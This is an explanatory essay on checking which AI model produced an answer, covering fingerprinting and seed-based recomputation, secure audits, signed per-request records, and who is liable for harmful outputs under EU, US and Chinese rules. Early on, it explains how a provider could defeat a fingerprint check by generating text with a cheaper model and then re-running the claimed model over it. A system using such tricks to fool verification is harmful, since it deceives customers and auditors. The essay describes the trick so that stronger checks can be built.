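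### Recomputing answers despite numerical noise

Someone who has the weights can skip the cryptography and run the model again. But rerunning the same model rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the checker has to decide how much difference to allow.

*TOPLOC* (2025) checks which model ran by using a fingerprint of the model's internal state. As the model writes, the provider records the largest values in its final hidden layer and their positions. The checker then runs the finished text through the model and compares the largest values with those recorded, allowing for small differences. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* reports no false alarms or misses in its own tests, which included changes of model, prompt and precision. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold failed to detect small changes such as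 reduced precision.

A fingerprint of this kind shows that the model the provider claims to use processed the answer, but it doesn't show that this model wrote it. The provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run the claimed model over the finished text, and send the fingerprint from that run. This would still save money, because a model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

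Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the random choices too. The provider and the checker share a seed, a number that determines all the random noise used in choosing tokens. At each step, many systems add noise to every token's score and pick the highest total. With the same seed, the checker should nearly always pick the same token, and in practice more than 98% match. When the choices differ, the checker calculates

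δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

Here v is the checker's token, p is the provider's, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise and T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1, the model scores "safe" at 4.1 and "fine" at 3.9, and the noise adds 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 4.3 for "safe" and 4.6 for "fine", so the checker picks "fine". If the provider returned "safe", δ would be the gap between the totals, 0.3. Rounding errors usually change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so they produce small values of δ, while a different model often produces large ones.

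This score, averaged over 300 tokens, separated 4-bit models from the originals with an AUROC above 0.999. A related fingerprint needed only two tokens to do the same, but it doesn't check the random choices. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. When the provider and the checker used different processors, the method struggled to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model.

An auditor could recompute 149 random answers instead of demanding proofs of them, but some honest answers might fail the check. If the auditor set the threshold so that 1% of honest answers failed, 149 honest answers would produce one or two failures on average, so the auditor would need to investigate a single failure further.

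To recompute an output, the checker needs the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, and the seed. At a temperature of zero there is no random noise, so the checker doesn't need the seed, and anyone can already spot-check a provider that serves an open-weight model with no hidden prompt. For A and C, only the company or someone it trusts with the weights could recompute the output.

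### Audits that keep both sides' secrets

Protected hardware can also run the audit itself, which is useful because neither side wants to share what the audit needs: the company's weights and the questions written by auditors such as the ARC Prize Foundation.

A company and its auditors can test a model without seeing each other's material. They agree on a small test program, read its code and check its measurement on a protected machine. The company encrypts the weights for that program, and the auditors encrypt their questions and marking rules. The program runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the weights and of the questions, and deletes everything else. If a service later attests that it is running the same weights, readers know that the score belongs to the model in use.

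The program must release very little information. A total score on 1,000 questions carries at most about 10 bits, but a list of all the model's answers could reveal the questions. A company that could rerun the test with slightly altered weights might also learn about the questions from changes in its score, so the auditors should limit the number of runs. Marking must also happen inside the protected area, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for answers that an expert has to judge.

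South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) offer a purely cryptographic version, in which a company proves that a model with secret weights achieved a stated benchmark score. FlashProve's one-token proofs would suit multiple-choice tests. At 111 tokens a second, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. These proofs hide the weights from the auditors, but the company still sees the questions because it has to run the model on them.

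### A signed record for the invented assistant

Proving that a server runs the genuine A doesn't show that A produced a particular answer. The invented company could truthfully attest that its server runs A and still send 2% of requests to C on another machine. Each answer therefore needs its own record covering the whole path of the request.

The blogger Kind lists four things that a user might want to verify: the input, the settings, the model and the output. Those are enough for a request to a single model. The assistant also has a router and safeguards, so its record would need more:

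| Part of the record | What it contains | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact question and a random number from the user | Return an old answer to a similar question |
| Hidden instructions | The hash of all text that the company added | Change the instructions without changing the model |
| Router | The hash of its program, the information it used and its choice | Attest A and send the request to C |
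| Safeguards | The hash and verdict of each safety classifier, and any change to the prompt or model | Weaken an answer without telling the user |
| Models | The hash, precision and settings of every model that tried to answer | Leave out a fallback |
| Answer | The exact text delivered and the reason it ended | Edit the answer or cut it short |
| Sequence | A running number and the hash of the previous record | Delete a record without leaving a gap |

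The company's own signature isn't enough to prove which model ran. Song describes such a receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Protected hardware could sign each part instead, or the company could attach proofs. Either would help an auditor now and might make the record more useful in a later dispute over a harmful answer.

No existing proof system covers everything in the table. In Song's design, the commitment includes hidden prompts and the sampling rule, but external classifiers and other models need separate commitments. Sable requires the user to see the entire prompt, so it would not work for an assistant with secret instructions. Attestation is more practical for the router and the classifiers, because the same protected program can run them and record what they did.

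The company could keep its routing rule secret and publish only the hash. Users would then know that the same rule applied to everyone, but not what it was. A rule that sent known auditors to a better model would pass this check, so someone independent would still have to read the rule.

The auditor could also use the records to identify C's answers, whose model hash would match neither A's nor B's, and measure C's failure rate without learning anything else about C.

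## Deciding who is responsible for an answer

A signed record can prove that model C produced a harmful answer without settling who is responsible for it. Someone trained C, someone wrote the rule that sent the question to it, and someone built the safety classifier that did not block the answer. The company that sells the assistant may have done all of this work or very little of it.

### The problem of many hands

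When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame for all of it. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) calls this the problem of many hands. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early complaints all contributed. The paper names three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning raises new versions of all four barriers.

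*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the problem to answers that several companies now produce together by passing data to one another. Each company can see only a short way along the chain, up to what the paper calls its "accountability horizon". A manager can order colleagues to hand over a log, but usually needs a contract or a court to get one from a supplier's supplier. Researchers can't easily supply the missing information either, because *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that few studies have documented which companies depend on which.

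*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from how components interact, so that no single company created it. Suppose A's developer tests A on questions about medicines and finds that it reliably adds a warning about bleeding. The assistant's company then tells A to keep its answers under 50 words, and the warning disappears. The developer's tests were sound and the instruction was ordinary, but combining A with that instruction produced a dangerous answer.

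### Who explains, who could have prevented it, and who pays

The word "responsible" covers several ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation. An audit can avoid much of the confusion by asking who must explain the answer, who could have prevented the harm, and who has to pay for it. These may be different companies:

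| | What they should be able to explain | How they could have prevented the harm | When they might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and known weaknesses | Better training, or a warning to customers | The model itself was defective, or a contract requires it |
| Host | Precision, serving software and any added instructions | Running the model as its developer intended | Its own changes caused the harm |
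| Router operator | Why this model got this question | Sending the question to a more suitable model | The routing rule was at fault |
| Company facing the user | The answer as a whole | Testing the full service, adding checks, limiting its use | Usually first, because it dealt with the user |
| User | The question asked and what they did next | Checking the answer, where that was reasonable | They bear any loss that nobody else covers |

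One company can fill several of these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is a sensible test for dividing compensation costs between companies, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an injured user is compensated at all, because the user would first have to establish what each party in the chain did, knew and controlled.

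### A chatbot case that needed no model name

A Canadian tribunal avoided that difficulty in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

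Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

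The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision names neither a model nor a developer. A screenshot of the answer was enough evidence for Moffatt's claim. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would suit many routed services. If a company carelessly gives a customer a wrong answer, the customer shouldn't need to know which supplier wrote it to hold the company responsible.

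Knowing which model produced an output matters more when a claim targets one model or its developer. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London considered whether an image generator infringed Getty's trade marks by reproducing its watermarks. The judge found limited infringement by some early versions. She rejected the claim for two later versions because Getty had no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced the watermarks with them. Part of the outcome therefore depended on which version had made which picture, although the case involved no hidden router.

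A model's supplier can also be sued over another company's product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her claims proceed against the chatbot's maker and Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether that theory was right.

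### Duties along the chain in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is normally the system's "provider", even if others developed the models in it. A business that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". The invented company would be the assistant's provider, and an airline that put the assistant on its website would be a deployer.

Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can do and where they fail. Developers of many free and open-source models are exempt, unless the models pose systemic risk. The invented company could therefore demand documents about A but might get none about B.

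The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Providers and deployers must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

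Most of this does not apply yet, because the amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other main changes concern supervision and leave the Act's risk-based approach intact, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Even after 2027, a general assistant that answers a question about medicines would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

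None of the Act's transparency rules for chatbots requires anyone to name the model. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also add a machine-readable mark to generated text, but this mark can show that AI wrote the text without identifying the model. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the marking deadline for systems already on the market in August.

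### The new EU rules on who pays

The AI Act leaves compensation mostly to other laws. The most important is Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products, which treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. A substantial modification can bring a product under the new rules, so a large update in 2027 might bring in an assistant launched in 2025.

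An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but two provisions make this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if:

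- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

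The invented company counts as the assistant's manufacturer because it sells the product under its own name. A's developer may also be liable if A is a defective component. If both are liable for the same damage, the user can claim the full sum from either and leave them to divide it. If the defective component is free software developed outside any business activity, the user can claim only against the company that built it into a product. Terms of service can't remove these rights, but a court may reduce the payment if the user was also at fault.

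The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone who only lost money, as Moffatt did, would need another legal basis for a claim. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so such claims depend mainly on national law and contracts.

A wrong answer may also fall outside the directive. Under its recitals, information is not a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and one of them was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its assistant's answer is information too. The user would reply that the defect is in the software, which generates dangerous answers.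 The user's argument seems stronger when the same question repeatedly gets a wrong answer, because that points to a fault in the system. The Florida judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction, allowing claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. Until a court rules on an assistant's answer, it is uncertain whether the directive covers it.

### When substitution becomes deception

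In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. According to a comment to the FTC from the advocacy group Free Press (2026), the agency must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning that it could affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was fooled.

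The easiest case to judge is a seller who names one model and serves another. If the unofficial resellers described earlier sold "GPT-5" and supplied a small open-weight model, they made a false claim about what their customers were paying for. The case of the invented assistant is harder because its company never names a model. The company's silence would be deceptive only if reasonable customers assumed something untrue about what produces their answers, and if the difference mattered to them. A customer who pays for "our most advanced model" might well assume that it answers every question.

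A pending case may test this. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) reports on a proposed class action filed in California in June. The subscribers allege that Perplexity, an AI search company, cut their access to a research feature and sent their queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. The court might decide the case on the reduced access alone, without ruling on the alleged use of less capable models.

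In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that companies steer toward undisclosed objectives. Its approach to disclosure could also apply to substitution, which the statement doesn't specifically address. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and a company can't bury it in its terms of service. By that standard, one passage in a 319-page system card probably wouldn't have been enough to tell ordinary users about the hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

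The proposal is contested, partly because it suggests that federal law can override state AI laws. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that consumers should know when a system pursues objectives they wouldn't expect, but argues that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also rejected the idea that companies can blame their AI agents. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson's September 2026 remark that "audit trails tell the real story" and concludes that companies will in effect need detailed, unalterable logs to defend themselves. That is a columnist's prediction, not a legal requirement, but a company without logs would find it hard to show which model it had served.

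### What contracts can settle

Contracts can settle questions that the law leaves open, especially between businesses. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites legal experts who say that access to a model usually counts as a service. This makes warranty rules written for goods hard to apply, so the customer depends on the wording of the contract. A promise to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, like Anthropic's, is useful but doesn't cover the router or the safety classifiers.

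Consumers in the EU have some protection without having to negotiate it. Under Directive (EU) 2019/770, a business that supplies a digital service over time can make changes beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The consumer must not have to pay extra, and the business must explain the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the business must give notice in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days. Replacing A with a much weaker model would probably count as such a change, but the consumer would first have to notice it, which is difficult when the screen looks the same.

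A business that buys the assistant for its own customers can ask for more, such as a list of every model that may answer, 30 days' notice of any change to that list, and logs kept for as long as someone could sue. The contract should also say who pays if the supplier can't produce the log for a disputed answer. Without that clause, the supplier saves money by keeping poor records while the buyer bears the risk of a dispute.

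### China's rule on displaying model names

China goes further than the EU or the United States in requiring AI services to name their models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that generative AI products already in use must display their model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the product or on its details page. The requirement is part of a scheme for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed a filing and 481 applications or functions had registered.

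The two numbers correspond to different positions in the supply chain. Registration is for services that directly call a model that has already completed its filing, according to the Guangzhou industry and technology bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A Chinese user can therefore often find out that an app relies on another company's model, which Cursor's first customers had to work out for themselves.

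A details page describes the product, not individual answers. If a service used three models, a page that named all three would still not show which model and version had answered a particular question.

### Getting machine output into court

A user who sues over a harmful answer first has to show that the assistant gave it. US federal courts require enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. A user can testify that a screenshot shows the conversation, and the company's own log can confirm it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result.

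商傳媒 reports a concern that hidden routing breaks the chain of evidence, because nobody can tell which model, version or precision produced a text. This matters if a party relies on the output being accurate. It matters much less if the user only wants to prove that the assistant gave dangerous advice, because the user can do that without showing that the answer was correct or which model wrote it.

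Proposed Rule 707 depends on the same distinction. An expert witness who relies on AI already has to show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who only "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to that witness. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes a law professor's clearer example, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

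The first draft of Rule 707 applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters found that term too broad. In May 2026 the committee declined for now to recommend the rule and revised it. The new draft applies to "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably, and requires notice to the other side.

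Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving toward shelving the project. Meanwhile, the Canadian province of Ontario has drafted rules on AI evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

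For an auditor, these rules matter most when the evidence is a test result. If a classifier finds that C probably wrote an answer, a court will want to know how often the classifier is wrong. Rule 702 already requires an auditor who testifies as an expert to answer that question. Rule 707 would also require an answer from a party that submits the classifier's output without an expert.

### One harmful answer

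Suppose the invented company launches a new version of its assistant in the EU in January 2027. Another developer runs model A, a hosting company runs model B, and the assistant's company trained model C and operates the router. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The assistant says yes and gives no warning. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the user ends up in hospital and loses €30,000.

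The user has a screenshot, which is enough to start a claim against the company. To find out what went wrong, and which business should finally pay, someone has to collect six records:

| Record | Who holds it | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request, with any earlier conversation | The user and the company | The company can argue that the user never mentioned warfarin |
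| Model version | Whoever runs the model: A's developer, B's host or the company | Nobody can rerun the question on the right model, or show that an update caused the error |
| Routing decision | The company | The company can't show that the fault was A's or B's, so it may have to bear the whole cost |
| Hidden instructions | The company, and any host that adds its own | A developer can blame the instructions, and the company can't disprove it |
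| Safeguard version | The company or the model's developer | Nobody can tell whether a check failed, was switched off or didn't exist yet |
| Time | Everyone, if their clocks agree | The other records can't be matched to one another or to a known fault |

Suppose the records show that the question went to B, and that the host had reduced B's precision the day before without telling anyone. Given the same request and instructions, the original B warns about bleeding in 99 of 100 trials, while the host's version does so in 60. The company is still responsible to the user, but it has a good case for recovering money from the host. If the records show instead that C wrote the answer, the company has nobody to recover money from, because it trained C, chose it for the question and sold the result.

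If the routing record is missing, the company may rely on statistics. With the failure rates used earlier, C would write about two thirds of the harmful answers, even though A answers 80% of requests. That would suggest that the company, rather than A's developer, is responsible. However, those rates are averages over all topics, and C may never receive questions about medicines. Courts also hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable just because it ran the only licensed bus route on the street where an unidentified bus had forced a driver off the road.

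The consequences of a missing record also depend on where the user sues. In the EU, if a company has the routing log and withholds it after a court order, the court presumes that its product was defective. This duty covers only evidence the company has, so if it never kept a log, the user would have to argue that the lack of records made proof excessively difficult. In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. A court can tell a jury to assume that a lost record was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days would usually face no penalty if nobody had complained by then.

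Six months is also too short a time to keep records, because the new EU directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with an outer limit of normally ten years. At 5 kilobytes per record, a service with a million requests a day would produce about 1.8 terabytes a year, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Privacy is the harder problem, since many of those records would contain people's medical questions.

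The six records describe only what the machines did. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarizes an earlier proposal by Cobbe and colleagues to keep records of the whole process, including human decisions. Here the investigator would want to know who approved the routing rule and whether anyone had tested it on questions about medicines. More paperwork doesn't necessarily help, though. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping can reshape the organizations that have to do it. A company could easily end up recording what is simple to log but not the reasons for its choices.

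### Should every answer name its model?

A label on each answer would take almost no effort to add, and the Claude apps already show one when a fallback model takes over. With labels, users could report faults more precisely, and auditors could measure C's failure rate directly. Labels would also make it harder for a company to replace an expensive model without anyone noticing.

Companies object that labels would reveal their routing rules. Sakana AI, for example, treats Fugu's choice of models as proprietary. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor could send a few thousand varied questions and learn from the labels which model the company considers best for each subject. Someone could also use this method to look for the least protected model. But this is a reason to keep the rules secret from the public, not from a court or an independent auditor.

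Labels that name the model could also mislead users. Most people don't know how one version of a model differs from another, and may trust a famous name too much. A name also leaves out the hidden instructions and safeguards, so users might blame the model for a fault in the company's prompt. When several models contribute to an answer, a single name would be wrong. Companies could replace names with stable codes such as "model 3, version 12". These would hide suppliers' names and still let auditors group the answers, but, like names, they would reveal how the company routes requests between models.

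A sealed log would avoid most of these problems. Each answer would come with only a receipt number and a time. The company would store the six records under that number, and an auditor, regulator or court could open them when someone reported harm. Courts already handle sensitive logs in a similar way. When *The New York Times* and others sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details.

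Users would have to trust the company to write the log honestly, and signed records like those described earlier would help. The rules for opening the log matter just as much, because the seal would mainly protect the company if it could refuse requests or choose which auditor made them. An injured user should be able to have an independent person open the record for their own answer without first proving that the product was defective. Auditors should also be able to open a random sample of records, because most people who receive a bad answer never find out.

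A company that sells access to a particular model should name any substitute on the answer itself. A customer who pays for one model and gets another needs to know at once, while there is still time to reject the answer or ask for a refund, so a sealed log is not enough. If an assistant promises no particular model, a receipt and a log that outsiders can open would give an injured user most of the information a label could, as well as the instructions and safeguards that a label leaves out.
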